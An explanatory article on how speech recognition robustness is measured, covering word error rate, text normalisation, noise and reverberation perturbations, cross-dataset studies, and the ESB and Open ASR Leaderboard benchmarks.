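# Audio robustness benchmarks for speech recognition: error rates across datasets and controlled perturbation suites

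## How speech recognition is scored and what degrades a recording

Automatic speech recognition (ASR) converts speech into text. It is used for captions, dictation, meeting transcripts and voice assistants. A recogniser is robust if it stays accurate when there is street noise, the speaker is across an echoing room, the telephone line is poor or the accent is unfamiliar. Researchers measure robustness with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of recordings with reference transcripts and a rule for scoring a recogniser's output against them.

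### Word error rate and character error rate

The standard score is the word error rate (WER). A program lines up the recogniser's output with the reference transcript and finds the smallest number of single-word changes that would turn one into the other. There are three kinds of change: a wrong word in place of the right one (a substitution, S), a missing word (a deletion, D) and an extra word (an insertion, I). With N words in the reference,

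WER = 100% × (S + D + I) / N

Suppose the reference is "Mr. Jones left his keys in the car." and the recogniser returns "mister jones left keys in the old cart". Ignoring the spelling of "Mr.", capitalisation and punctuation, the output has one substitution ("cart" for "car"), one deletion ("his") and one insertion ("old"). That makes three errors against eight reference words, a WER of 37.5%. WER can be much higher on real telephone speech. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count six substitutions, three insertions and one deletion in a 13-word stretch of one call, a WER of 76.9%.

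WER can exceed 100% because the number of insertions has no limit. *Robust Speech Recognition via Large-Scale Weak Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which introduced OpenAI's recogniser Whisper, reports a WER of 225.8% for one of the smaller Whisper models on Mongolian. Substitutions and deletions together cannot outnumber the reference words, so the output must have contained at least 1.25 inserted words per reference word.

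The WER for a whole test set is usually the total number of errors across all recordings divided by the total number of reference words, as *Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) describes. A wrong transcript of a one-word recording therefore hardly changes the WER. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranks recognisers by the mean of their WERs on several datasets, so each dataset counts equally, whether it contains five hours of audiobooks or 100 hours of financial meetings.

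WER also weights every word equally, so missing "Tuesday" counts the same as missing "of". Jurafsky and Martin note that researchers would generally like to weight content words more heavily but have not found a measure that suits every application.

Character error rate (CER) applies the same calculation to characters. In the example, "cart" for "car" counts as one wrong character instead of a whole wrong word, and the total is nine changes for 37 characters, including spaces, or about 24%. CER suits languages written without spaces between words. For Chinese, Japanese, Thai, Lao and Burmese, Radford and colleagues insert a space after every character before scoring, which turns WER into CER.

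### Text normalisation

If words must match exactly, the output about Mr. Jones has five errors. Two of these occur because "Mister" does not match "Mr." and "jones" does not match "Jones". They raise the WER from 37.5% to 62.5%, although the recogniser got both words right. To avoid this, researchers normalise the reference and the output by rewriting them into a common form before comparing them.

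Normalisers vary in how much they change. In *Rethinking Evaluation in ASR* (2021), Likhomanenko, Xu and colleagues put the Common Voice transcripts in lower case, removed punctuation and expanded abbreviations such as "mr." to "mister". Radford and colleagues' English normaliser also deletes fillers such as "um", expands contractions, changes British spellings to American ones and rewrites "Ten thousand dollars" as "$10000". It cut WER by up to half on several datasets, usually because of a quirk in the reference transcripts, such as a space inside every contraction. They developed the rules by looking for places where Whisper was penalised for harmless differences, and they warn that the result may favour Whisper's style of transcription.

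The choice of text normaliser affects comparisons between papers. On TED-LIUM, a collection of TED talks, Radford and colleagues report a WER of 4.0% for the large Whisper model, while Shah and colleagues, who only lower-case the text and strip punctuation, report 12.0%. For wav2vec 2.0, an older recogniser, the figures are 10.5% and 16.5%. Since two quite different models both look worse by six to eight points, the scoring is a likelier cause than the recognisers. TED-LIUM's reference transcripts keep hesitations and repetitions, and only the normaliser used by Radford and colleagues removes the fillers. Decoding settings and data preparation may account for some of the gap.

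Scores are less reliable outside English, where the Whisper normaliser does only basic clean-up and the way a language writes its numbers can affect the result. Evaluations often overlook this limitation, according to *The Hidden Cost of Digits* (2026). *OpenWER* (2026) compares Whisper's normaliser with the more conventional one from the JiWER software library on recordings in 52 languages.

### Noise and echo

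The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) states how strong the speech is relative to the noise, in decibels (dB):

SNR = 20 × log₁₀ (speech amplitude / noise amplitude)

Lower values mean noisier speech, and at 0 dB the two are equally strong. An experimenter who wants a particular SNR turns the formula round:

noise amplitude = 10^(−SNR/20) × speech amplitude

At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the noise has a tenth of the amplitude of the speech, and at 10 dB about 0.316 of it. To add noise at a chosen ratio, the experimenter takes a recording of traffic, for example, cuts or repeats it to match the length of the speech, and measures the average amplitude of each. If the speech averages 0.05 and the traffic 0.02, the traffic must be reduced to 0.0158 for a ratio of 10 dB, so the experimenter multiplies it by 0.79 before adding it to the speech. Repeating this at 20, 10 and 0 dB gives three severity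 levels of the same perturbation.

SNR measures the level of noise relative to speech but doesn't identify the type of noise. Radford and colleagues tested recognisers with white noise (a steady hiss) and, separately, with the noise of a crowded pub at the same SNRs. SNR is also averaged over the recording, so a slammed door and a constant hum can have the same SNR but obscure different words.

Echo needs another method, because it consists of the speech itself arriving late. If someone makes a short click in a room, a microphone picks up the click, then the first reflections from walls and furniture, then a fading tail. A record of that sequence is the room impulse response (RIR), and software can also calculate one for an imaginary room. To make clean speech sound as if someone spoke it there, a program convolves the speech with the RIR. It treats the recording as a long series of clicks,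 one for each audio sample, gives every click the full response of the room, scaled to the strength of that click, and adds up the overlapping results. In symbols, with speech x, room response h and output y,

y[n] = Σₖ h[k] · x[n − k]

If a room's response is 1, 0, 0.5, the sound arrives directly and an echo at half strength follows two samples later. Speech samples of 2, 1 and 3 then become 2, 1, 4, 0.5 and 1.5. The third value is the third speech sample plus half of the first, and the last two values are only echo.

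RT60, the usual measure of how reverberant a room is, is the time sound takes to fall by 60 dB, or to a thousandth of its amplitude. Large rooms with hard surfaces have long RT60s. Shah and colleagues use simulated rooms at four severity levels, with average RT60s of 0.27, 0.58, 0.99 and 1.33 seconds. A word in natural conversation lasts about a quarter of a second, according to Jurafsky and Martin. With an RT60 of one second, sound fades by only about 15 dB in that time, so each word runs into the next.

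### Microphone distance and speaking style

Near-field speech is recorded with a microphone close to the mouth, such as a headset. Far-field speech is recorded from across a table or room, so the voice is weaker, the echo is stronger relative to the voice, and other sounds interfere. Far-field speech is the most common case of compound degradation, in which two or more degradations occur together.

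Speaking style affects error rates separately from acoustics. People tend to speak slowly and clearly when they read aloud or talk to a machine, but not when they talk to each other, and Jurafsky and Martin call conversation between people the hardest kind of speech to recognise. In 2022 results, the large Whisper model had a WER of 2.7% on clean audiobook readings, 16.9% on business meetings recorded through headsets, and 36.4% on the same meetings recorded through a distant microphone. The increase from headsets to the distant microphone is a fair measure of the effect of distance, but the increase from audiobooks to headset meetings is only a rough guide to the effect of conversational style because the speakers and vocabulary also differ.

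Processing after the microphone can also degrade a recording. Telephone audio sampled at 8 kHz contains nothing above 4 kHz, whereas most speech datasets are sampled at 16 kHz or higher. Filters, speed changes and sound effects also alter recordings.

### Average-case and worst-case robustness

The word "robust" covers two different quantities, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, separate for image classifiers. Let f be the model, x an input and y the correct answer. Average-case robustness is the accuracy to expect when a degradation c comes from a set C of common ones, ideally with each as frequent as it is in the world:

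E over c in C of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ]

Worst-case robustness is the accuracy left after someone has searched for the most harmful small change δ to the input, within a size limit b:

min over ‖δ‖ < b of P( f(x + δ) = y )

Speech recognition is scored by word error rate (WER) instead of accuracy. A recording can be degraded by an adversarial perturbation, which is computed to make the recogniser fail while a listener still understands the words. Such a perturbation typically targets a particular recogniser, whereas traffic noise is the same whichever recogniser is used. Hendrycks and Dietterich observed that speech research had concentrated on common degradations because these are always present and remained unsolved.

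### Kinds of recogniser

Most current recognisers begin with an encoder, a neural network that turns audio into a sequence of numerical vectors. They differ in how they convert those vectors into text.

- A CTC model (connectionist temporal classification) picks a letter or a blank for each short slice of audio, then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks; given the audio, each choice is independent of the others.
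- An encoder-decoder model, such as Whisper, writes the transcript piece by piece, using both the audio and the text it has written so far.
- A transducer adds to the CTC scheme a second network that tracks the earlier output, and it can transcribe while the speaker is still talking.
- A speech language model uses as its decoder a large language model that has already learned from large amounts of text.

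Among the decoders of the open models that Srivastav and colleagues listed in March 2026, 32 were of the encoder-decoder type, 26 used CTC, 12 were language models and eight were transducers. Knowledge of the language helps a decoder transcribe unclear audio, but it can also lead the decoder to produce fluent text that nobody spoke, an error called hallucination.

### The datasets and the two ways of testing

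A small group of datasets recurs throughout the literature.

| Dataset | Speech | Recording |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech | Audiobooks in English, read by volunteers | Mostly quiet; "clean" and "other" portions |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks in English | Professional recordings of a single speaker |
| Common Voice | Sentences read by volunteers in more than 130 languages | Contributors' own equipment; quality varies widely |
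| Switchboard | Conversations in English between strangers | Telephone, 8 kHz, early 1990s |
| CHiME (CHiME-6) | Dinner parties of four people, in English | Real homes; near and distant microphones |
| AMI | Meetings in English | Near and distant microphones |
| VoxPopuli | Speeches in the European Parliament, in many languages | Parliamentary recordings |
| FLEURS | Wikipedia sentences read by native speakers in 102 languages | Read speech; same sentences across languages |

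The names of LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" portions can mislead, because the corpus sorts speakers by their error rates on an existing recogniser, with the lower rates in "clean". Speakers may be in "other" because of the recording, their accent or something else. The test portions are also small, at about five hours each for LibriSpeech's "clean" and "other" and under two hours for Switchboard.

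Researchers use such datasets to test robustness in two ways. In domain-transfer evaluation, they run a recogniser on datasets it did not train on and compare the error rates. Likhomanenko and colleagues trained the same kind of model on each of five public datasets and tested every version on all five. Radford and colleagues tested Whisper on a wide range of existing datasets without using their training portions. The second method is a perturbation suite, which applies a fixed set of known degradations, usually at several severity levels, to the same recordings. Shah and colleagues built theirs largely on LibriSpeech, TED-LIUM and Spanish audiobooks, and report WER degradation (WERD), the rise in WER over the clean version. Adding pub noise to LibriSpeech at 10 dB changes only the noise, whereas moving from LibriSpeech to CHiME-6 changes the speakers, words, room and microphones together.

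## The case for testing on many datasets

A recording of a real meeting combines the things that make meetings hard to transcribe, such as interruptions, a distant microphone, fan noise and company jargon. An experimenter who adds noise to an audiobook has to choose the noise, its level and the room, and the speaker is still reading from a book. Domain-transfer evaluation requires none of these choices, and because the datasets already come with human transcripts, testing on another one takes little more than computing time.

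Supporters of testing on many datasets argue that one dataset is never enough. A recogniser learns peculiarities of its training data that lower its error rate only on test recordings from the same source. They also argue that the average error rate over enough different datasets predicts how well a recogniser will work in use. The evidence that single-dataset scores are misleading is much stronger than the evidence that these averages predict performance in use.

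### One architecture, five training sets

Likhomanenko and colleagues at Facebook used the same design for all their models, a Transformer with 270 million parameters and a CTC output. They trained five models on one public English dataset each: Wall Street Journal articles read aloud (WSJ), TED-LIUM, Common Voice, LibriSpeech, and Switchboard combined with Fisher, a larger collection of telephone conversations. They trained a sixth, the joint model, on all five datasets together. They converted all audio to 16 kHz, tuned the models on separate validation recordings and kept the test recordings for the final comparison.

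They also tested every model on an in-house collection of social media videos with varied speakers, accents, topics and acoustics, divided into "clean", "noisy" and "extreme" portions. For comparison, they trained another model on 5,000 hours of such video.

The table shows WERs in per cent under greedy decoding, which takes the most probable letter at each step without a separate language model. The public mean covers all five datasets, including the telephone recordings, and the video column is the mean of the three video portions.

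| Training data (hours) | WSJ | TED-LIUM | Common Voice | LibriSpeech clean | LibriSpeech other | Public mean | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSJ (81.5) | 11.7 | 42.1 | 78.0 | 32.7 | 54.0 | 50.4 | 73.2 |
| TED-LIUM (452) | 9.9 | 7.9 | 36.7 | 12.4 | 22.6 | 20.0 | 33.4 |
| Common Voice (693) | 9.7 | 47.0 | 15.4 | 36.3 | 39.1 | 31.2 | 69.8 |
| LibriSpeech (960) | 7.9 | 13.0 | 29.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 | 17.4 | 38.8 |
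| Switchboard and Fisher (2,300) | 9.5 | 12.4 | 50.7 | 14.4 | 28.6 | 20.6 | 35.8 |
| Joint (4,500) | 2.0 | 5.7 | 13.2 | 2.5 | 5.9 | 6.6 | 23.8 |
| In-house video (5,000) | – | – | – | – | – | – | 20.5 |

The LibriSpeech model has a WER of 2.7% on LibriSpeech's clean portion and 29.9% on Common Voice, eleven times as high. Poor transfer explains only part of this, because Common Voice is hard for every model, and even the one trained on it has a WER of 15.4%. Comparing models on a single dataset is safer, since the recordings are the same for every model. On Common Voice, the LibriSpeech model makes about twice as many errors as the Common Voice model. On clean LibriSpeech, the Common Voice model makes 13 times as many errors as the LibriSpeech model.

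Transfer also varies between pairs of datasets. The LibriSpeech and TED-LIUM models do fairly well on each other's recordings, but the LibriSpeech model has a WER of 27.6% on Switchboard, against 6.9% for the model trained on telephone speech. All the other models beat the WSJ model on the WSJ test set, probably because WSJ's 81.5 hours are too little training data. Likhomanenko and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of a dataset's size from that of its content. But size alone does not explain the differences, since the TED-LIUM model did better on the videos than the telephone model, which had five times as much training data.

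The joint model beat each specialist model on the specialist's own test set. A recogniser therefore doesn't have to lose accuracy on audiobooks to transcribe telephone calls well, and a low score on one dataset alone is a sign of narrow training.

The joint model also did well on the videos, coming within about three points of the model trained on 5,000 hours of video despite having trained on none. One hour of further training on video closed the gap, while further training with added noise and echo instead helped much less. The dinner-party recordings of CHiME-6 were harder. The joint model's WER on them was 56.9%, better than that of any single-dataset model (67.0% to 95.8%) but far above its public mean of 6.6%. A good average can therefore show which recogniser is better without indicating its error rate in a difficult room.

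### Which test sets predicted the video results

Likhomanenko and colleagues then asked which public test set best predicts the error rate on the videos. For each set, they fitted a straight line relating the models' WERs on that set to their average WERs on the videos. The r² of each line is the share of the variation in video WER that it accounts for. TED-LIUM was the best predictor, with an r² of 0.9, and Common Voice was the worst, with 0.2.

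These figures rest on only seven models: the five specialists, the joint model and a version of the joint model trained with noise. The source table lists each model several times with different decoding, so the data points are not independent. Removing just the model trained on Common Voice raises the r² for Common Voice under greedy decoding from about 0.26 to about 0.86. That model does well on Common Voice and very badly on the videos, which pulls the fitted line away from the other six. The low r² is therefore mainly evidence that a test set is a poor guide to how models trained on the same dataset perform on other data, and it doesn't show that Common Voice recordings are uninformative.

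A second analysis used all seven test sets at once, with results from six models. With more unknowns than data points, ordinary regression would fit perfectly whether or not the predictors were useful, so Likhomanenko and colleagues used the lasso, a form of regression that pushes the weights of unhelpful predictors to zero. The fit had an r² between 0.975 and 0.999, with a substantial positive weight only on TED-LIUM and none on WSJ or clean LibriSpeech. The researchers say a larger study would be needed for a firm conclusion.

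They nevertheless conclude that the average over a large enough set of benchmarks is a good proxy for performance on noisy real-world speech. Their greedy-decoding results partly support this. Across the seven models, the public mean has an r² of about 0.86 with the video WER, compared with about 0.96 for TED-LIUM alone. Among the five specialists, the LibriSpeech model ranks first on the public mean but third on the videos, behind the TED-LIUM and telephone models. Three of the five public datasets consist of people reading aloud, which favours a model trained on audiobooks. Adding more read speech would not have made the average more representative.

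### Effective robustness and the Whisper comparison

Two recognisers can have the same WER on a familiar dataset and very different WERs elsewhere. Radford and colleagues measured this with effective robustness, a concept that Taori and colleagues had introduced for image classifiers in 2020. It compares a model's results on unfamiliar data with those expected from its score on a reference dataset. In terms of WER:

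effective robustness = expected WER on other datasets, given the reference WER − actual WER on those datasets

The expected score on other datasets comes from how existing models' scores there relate to their scores on the reference dataset. A recogniser that improves equally on the reference dataset and the others follows that relationship and gains no effective robustness. Overall robustness is the average score across all the datasets.

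Radford and colleagues used clean LibriSpeech as the reference because many published models had trained on it. They matched the large Whisper model with a version of wav2vec 2.0 that was trained on LibriSpeech and had the same WER on the reference, 2.7%. On Common Voice, wav2vec 2.0 had a WER of 29.9% and Whisper 9.0%. On CHiME-6 the figures were 65.8% and 25.5%, and on CORAAL, a collection of interviews with speakers of African American English, they were 35.6% and 16.2%. Across 13 test sets other than the reference, wav2vec 2.0 averaged 29.3% and Whisper 12.8%. The smallest gap was on LibriSpeech's "other" portion, at 6.2% against 5.2%, so a second test set from the same corpus would have shown almost none of the difference.

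The Whisper comparison also bears on claims that machines transcribe as well as people. In 2015 the Deep Speech 2 paper reported that its recogniser had a WER of 5.3% on clean LibriSpeech, against 5.8% for human transcribers. By 2021 the best recogniser had reached 1.4%. But models trained on LibriSpeech that matched or beat a human transcriber on that dataset made roughly twice as many errors as the human on others. Radford and colleagues explain that the models have trained on hundreds of hours of speech from the same source as the test, while people take it without such practice. LibriSpeech scores therefore measure different abilities in people and models, and testing on unfamiliar datasets makes the comparison fairer.

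The comparison doesn't establish why Whisper transfers better, because the two recognisers differ in architecture, in the amount and variety of training data, and in whether the decoder has learned to use context. The text normaliser may also favour Whisper. To isolate the effect of the amount of data, the team trained medium-sized Whisper models on different fractions of the full collection and averaged their WERs over 12 English datasets.

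| Training audio (hours) | Average English WER (%) |
|---|---|
| 3,405 | 30.5 |
| 6,811 | 19.6 |
| 13,621 | 14.4 |
| 27,243 | 12.3 |
| 54,486 | 10.9 |
| 681,070 | 9.9 |

Most of the gain came from the first few tens of thousands of hours of training data. The last step multiplied the data by 12.5 but lowered the average error rate by only one point. Radford and colleagues suggest that the models may have been approaching human accuracy on English or needed more training. These results are now dated, and in March 2026 Whisper large-v3 was about two points behind the leaders on a newer set of English tests.

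### ESB: one system for every dataset

Comparisons between papers remained difficult because researchers often adapted their systems to each dataset. Gandhi, von Platen and Rush (2022) noted in *ESB* that Kaldi, a widely used speech toolkit, had a different preparation recipe for each of the ten datasets they considered. A team might suppress noise for one dataset and strip punctuation for another. Users can't adapt a system this way when they don't know what kind of audio it will receive.

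ESB, the End-to-end Speech Benchmark, therefore required a single system with the same architecture, training method and processing for every dataset. It covered eight English datasets:

- LibriSpeech, Common Voice, VoxPopuli, TED-LIUM and AMI (headset recordings);
- GigaSpeech, a collection of audiobooks, podcasts and YouTube videos;
- SPGISpeech, professionally transcribed calls in which companies present their earnings;
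- Earnings-22, similar calls with speakers from seven language regions.

Switchboard and CHiME-4, a noisy dataset recorded on a tablet, were optional because researchers must pay for them, and they did not count towards the main score.

ESB was less strict than the Whisper evaluation about training, since systems could train on each dataset's own training portion. It therefore tested whether one method works on every dataset, and less directly whether a finished model works on unfamiliar speech. ESB was stricter about text. Gandhi and colleagues kept each dataset's capital letters and punctuation, and treated "Apple" and "apple" as different words. They also counted every punctuation mark as a word, so a missing comma was a deletion. They argued that legal documents and financial transcripts need this formatting, and that some of it depends on sound, since a rising voice can turn a statement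 into a question.

ESB scores a system by its unweighted mean WER over the datasets, counting the average of the two LibriSpeech portions as one dataset. Gandhi and colleagues chose equal weights because they had no fair basis for other weights. They tested five systems and found that, in a fair comparison, these came within 2.6 percentage points of the best systems tuned to individual datasets, so general systems already sacrificed fairly little accuracy in 2022.

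### The Open ASR Leaderboard

In September 2023 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, launched the Open ASR Leaderboard, which uses most of the same datasets. Srivastav and colleagues report that it compared 86 systems, 74 of them open, by 27 March 2026. Anyone can submit a model, along with the code to run it and their own results. The maintainers rerun the code before listing the model, which removes much of the uncertainty in comparing figures from separate papers.

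The leaderboard had three public tracks:

- Short-form English uses recordings of up to 30 seconds, the length that Whisper processes at once. The March average covered eight test sets: AMI, Earnings-22, GigaSpeech, the two LibriSpeech portions, SPGISpeech, TED-LIUM and VoxPopuli.
- The multilingual track covers German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese, with read speech from FLEURS, CoVoST-2 and, except for German, audiobooks.
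- Long-form English uses complete earnings calls, TED talks and CORAAL interviews. A recogniser has to divide these into manageable pieces, and a poor division can cause errors that short clips never reveal.

In a Hugging Face discussion, the maintainers wrote that they left Common Voice out of the English average because they could not rule out that models had been trained on its test recordings. They also reversed ESB's decision on formatting by removing capitals and punctuation before scoring, using a normaliser that closely follows Whisper's. This lets recognisers that output plain lower-case words compete with those that produce punctuated, capitalised text, but the score no longer reflects whether a transcript is ready to publish.

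Srivastav and colleagues also report speed, measured as the duration of the audio divided by the time needed to transcribe it. Recognisers with similar error rates can differ greatly in speed. NVIDIA's Parakeet TDT 0.6B v2, tenth in short-form English with a WER of 6.05%, transcribed audio at 3,390 times real time. NVIDIA's Canary Qwen 2.5B, fourth with 5.63%, ran at 418 times real time on the same hardware.

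### What the standings show

The ranking of the recognisers depends heavily on the track. The table gives average WERs in per cent for nine of the systems as of March 2026; a dash marks a result missing from the published selection.

| System | Open | Short-form English | Multilingual | Long-form English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohere Transcribe | Yes | 5.42 | 3.83 | 9.73 |
| NVIDIA Canary Qwen 2.5B | Yes | 5.63 | – | 11.2 |
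| ElevenLabs Scribe v2 | No | 5.83 | 2.67 | 7.32 |
| AssemblyAI Universal 3 Pro | No | 6.21 | 3.23 | 8.34 |
| NVIDIA Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | Yes | 6.32 | 4.81 | 10.7 |
| Speechmatics Enhanced | No | 6.91 | 4.29 | 8.80 |
| RevAI Fusion | No | 7.12 | – | 9.54 |
| OpenAI Whisper large v3 | Yes | 7.44 | 4.81 | 11.2 |
| Meta Omnilingual ASR LLM 7B v2 | Yes | 8.14 | 4.39 | – |

Scribe v2 ranked seventh in short-form English but first in the other two tracks. RevAI Fusion trailed Canary Qwen by 1.5 points on short clips but led it by 1.7 on long recordings. Commercial systems took the top four places in long-form English. Srivastav and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained these systems for long recordings, but the reasons are unknown. The short-form ranking would therefore be a poor guide for someone choosing a system to transcribe hour-long interviews.

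In short-form English, the top ten systems were within 0.63 points of each other. The Facebook study doesn't support reading much into differences that small. Its models ranged from 6.6% to 50.4% on the public mean, and a measure that separates good recognisers from bad ones over that range may not reliably rank ten good ones with similar scores.

The average also hides large differences between datasets. Cohere Transcribe's WERs, which gmagazine lists in a republished comparison from July 2026, ranged from 1.25% on clean LibriSpeech to 10.86% on Earnings-22. Halving its errors on clean LibriSpeech would lower the eight-set average by 0.08 points, while removing a tenth of its errors on Earnings-22 would lower it by 0.14. Weighting the datasets equally therefore gives hard datasets more influence on the ranking than easy ones.

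By late 2026 the lowest error rates had fallen further. *Open ASR Leaderboard tests more than 60 speech recognition models for accuracy*, from The Decoder, described an earlier ranking in which Canary Qwen led with 5.63%. Audio8's *ARK-ASR-3B* later reached 5.04%. In December 2026 Cohere's second Transcribe model scored 4.39%, ranking first among open models and third overall, according to *Cohere's Free Transcribe 2 Beats Whisper and Tops the Open Speech Leaderboard* (Faisal, 2026).

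The models have improved, but these figures are not directly comparable because they come from versions of the leaderboard with different test sets. The average for ARK-ASR-3B omits TED-LIUM, one of the easier sets. Without TED-LIUM, the first Cohere Transcribe would have scored 5.84% instead of 5.42%. By December the leaderboard listed that model at 6.26%, presumably because the test sets had changed again. The second Cohere model therefore improved on the first by 1.87 points on the December tests, not the 1.03 points suggested by their headline scores.

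### Speech that the average leaves out

The case for averaging over many datasets depends on which speakers those datasets include. *AfriSpeech-MultiBench* (2025), a benchmark of African-accented English, argues that North American and British English dominate the leaderboard's datasets despite their range of settings. This seriously weakens the claim that averages predict performance in use, because a recogniser could top the leaderboard and still perform poorly for many English speakers in Lagos or Nairobi.

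The maintainers have responded by adding data. Bezzam, Banga and colleagues, in *The Open ASR Leaderboard Adds Its First Global South Language*, introduced Indian English and Hindi test sets with 4,888 speakers. Bezzam (2026), in *Egyptian and Nigerian English join the Open ASR Leaderboard*, announced two more varieties in November. Some of the new recordings are private, and when Hugging Face's *Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard* (2026) introduced private data in May, the default average excluded it. An advantage of testing on many datasets is that when someone identifies a missing group of speakers, recordings of them can be added.

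More speakers would not solve every problem, because WER counts all word errors equally. *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard* (Zhong and Bezzam, 2026) describes a test of 300 workplace recordings containing 1,482 exact values, such as file paths, phone numbers and commands. Whisper large v3 and Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 both had WERs near 10% on these recordings, but Whisper preserved 87.31% of the values and Parakeet 78.81%, a large difference for a voice assistant that acts on such values.

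Results from outside the leaderboard test more directly whether its scores predict performance on other speech. Orze, a system that combines three open recognisers by vote, averaged a WER of 3.81% on a revised version of the leaderboard's public English sets. On three samples of call-centre speech with various accents, its WER was between 7.0% and 9.9%, or about 1.8 to 2.6 times that average. On 300 recordings from MInDS-14, a collection of spoken banking requests, it was 31.0%. Two of the three component recognisers did even worse on these recordings alone, at 39.2% and 52.4%, so the recordings or their reference transcripts are probably difficult for any system.

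## The case for separate room and noise tests

Orze's component recognisers did very badly on the banking requests, which may have been noisy, echoing or wrongly transcribed. A single WER for the collection can't show which. Researchers who specialise in noise or room acoustics therefore vary one factor at a time, at known levels.

The results are also easier to apply because the strength of each perturbation is a physical quantity. A team building a voice assistant for cars can measure the SNR in its cars and compare recognisers at that SNR.

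### Aurora, REVERB and CHiME

The Aurora tests, from around 2000, are an early example. Aurora-2 has three test sets of spoken digits with added noise. Set A uses noises that also occur in the training data, set B uses new noises, and set C changes the transmission channel. The division matters because some methods work well only when the test resembles the training data. Droppo and Acero used Aurora-2 to study one such method in *Maximum Mutual Information SPLICE Transform for Seen and Unseen Conditions*.

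In *Experimental Framework for the Performance Evaluation of Speech Recognition Front-ends*, Hirsch (2001) moved from digits to newspaper sentences with a 5,000-word vocabulary. ISIP, the institute whose recogniser served as the baseline, listed six noises for this version: street traffic, train stations, cars, babble, restaurants and airports. The plan also included separate measurements of the effects of a different microphone, a lower sampling rate and data compression.

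The REVERB challenge did the same for echo. Its organisers supplied read newspaper sentences, some recorded in real rooms and some with simulated echo, for systems with one, two or eight microphones. They kept the background noise steady and moderate, at an SNR of about 20 dB, so that echo was the main difficulty. In *A summary of the REVERB challenge*, Kinoshita, Delcroix and colleagues (2016) count 49 speech recognition systems among the entries.

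The CHiME series moved towards natural recordings. CHiME-3 contains speech from buses, cafés, pedestrian areas and streets, with real and simulated versions of each, so researchers can still compare places. *Interpretable Representation Learning for Speech and Audio Signals Based on Relevance Weighting* (2020) reports that a baseline system had a WER of 22.5% on the real evaluation recordings from buses and 14.4% on those from streets. CHiME-5 replaced these places with dinner parties. *Acoustic modeling for Overlapping Speech Recognition* (Manohar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes how the guests' speech overlaps heavily and several microphone arrays record it.

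This realism reduced control over the test conditions. Goswami (2026) points out in *RIR-Mega-Speech* that CHiME-5 and CHiME-6 don't label each utterance with the strength of the echo. The released REVERB files also lack these labels, although the simulated ones have RT60s between 0.25 and 0.7 seconds. Without the labels, researchers can't plot error rates against echo strength.

### Building a noise test

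A noise test uses noise recordings that contain no intelligible speech. Otherwise, a recogniser could correctly transcribe a background voice, and the scoring program would count those words as insertion errors.

Many tests take their noise from *MUSAN* (Snyder, Chen and Povey, 2015), a collection made for detecting when someone is speaking. Only about six of its 109 hours are noise, and the rest is speech and music. The 929 noise files range from dial tones and fax machines to thunder, footsteps and idling cars. They come from sound-effect websites, so the experimenter has to decide how loud each one should be.

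For *WHAM!* (2019), Wichern, Antognini and colleagues used a calibrated microphone to record close to 80 hours of background sound at 44 places around San Francisco, mostly venues such as cafés, restaurants and bars. Software then estimated how much foreground speech each ten-second stretch contained. They kept a stretch only if the speech was more than 6 dB below the rest of the sound, which removed about 5% of the audio. They also kept all recordings from one place in the same portion of the dataset, so that no place appears in both the training and test data.

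Wichern and colleagues recorded conversations in some of the same places to find realistic levels. The speech ranged from 6 dB below the noise to 3 dB above it. This range hardly changed in louder places, because people raised their voices or moved closer together. WHAM! tested how well systems separate two speakers, but recognition researchers have reused its noise, often at much lower levels.

The next step is to scale the noise to the chosen SNR and add it to the speech, but laboratories calculate SNR differently. Radford and colleagues use the signal power of each recording, while Wichern and colleagues use a loudness measure that leaves out silence. If half of a recording is silence, its average power is half that of the speech alone. A nominal 10 dB based on average power is then about 13 dB while the person is talking, which makes the test easier.

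Mixing also fails to reproduce the Lombard effect, the changes in volume and other features of speech that people make when they talk in noise. An audiobook reader can't adjust to café noise that is added afterwards, whatever its level. *VAANI Noise Event Dataset* (2026) notes that speech and noise never occur in the same MUSAN recording, so the collection can't be used to study how they occur together.

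### Building a room test

A room test needs room impulse responses (RIRs), either measured in real rooms or calculated. In *RIR-Mega*, Goswami (2025) calculated 50,000 for simulated rectangular rooms with sides of 2 to 30 metres. The method treats each wall as a mirror, so a reflection reaches the microphone as if it came from the speaker's mirror image behind the wall. The distance to that image determines how late the reflection arrives and, together with the wall's absorption, how weak it is.

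For *RIR-Mega-Speech*, Goswami combined about 5,000 of these RIRs with LibriSpeech recordings to make 117.5 hours of echoing speech. The procedure has four steps.

1. Measure the RT60 of each RIR. A program squares the RIR and adds up the energy still to come after each moment, which gives a falling curve. It fits a straight line to the part between 5 and 35 dB below the start and extends the line to 60 dB.
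2. Measure the direct-to-reverberant ratio (DRR), which compares the sound that travels straight to the microphone with the sound that arrives by reflection.
3. Convolve the clean speech with the RIR, and store both measurements with the new file.
4. Transcribe the clean and echoing versions of the same recordings, and compare them pair by pair.

With h as the RIR, the ratio in the second step is

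DRR = 10 × log₁₀ (sum of h² in the direct sound / sum of h² elsewhere)

Direct sound here means the sound within a 2.5-millisecond window around the first arrival. If the direct sound has an amplitude of 1 and a single later echo has an amplitude of 0.5, the DRR is 10 × log₁₀(1/0.25), or about 6 dB. A test needs both DRR and RT60 because a speaker who walks away from the microphone lowers the DRR, while the room's RT60 stays much the same.

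On 1,500 pairs, the small Whisper model had a WER of 5.20% on the clean versions and 7.70% on the echoing ones. Goswami resampled the recordings to estimate a 95% confidence interval of 2.06 to 2.98 points for the 2.50-point difference. The WER rose from about 6% at RT60s of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds to about 10% at 1.0 to 1.2 seconds. It was highest when the RT60 was long and the DRR was low.

Goswami then added white noise, at SNRs between 10 and 15 dB, to 500 of the echoing recordings, and the WER rose from 8.0% to 30.95%. In a test that applied both degradations together, the noise would have caused most of the errors and hidden the differences between rooms. This is the best evidence here for testing room effects and noise separately.

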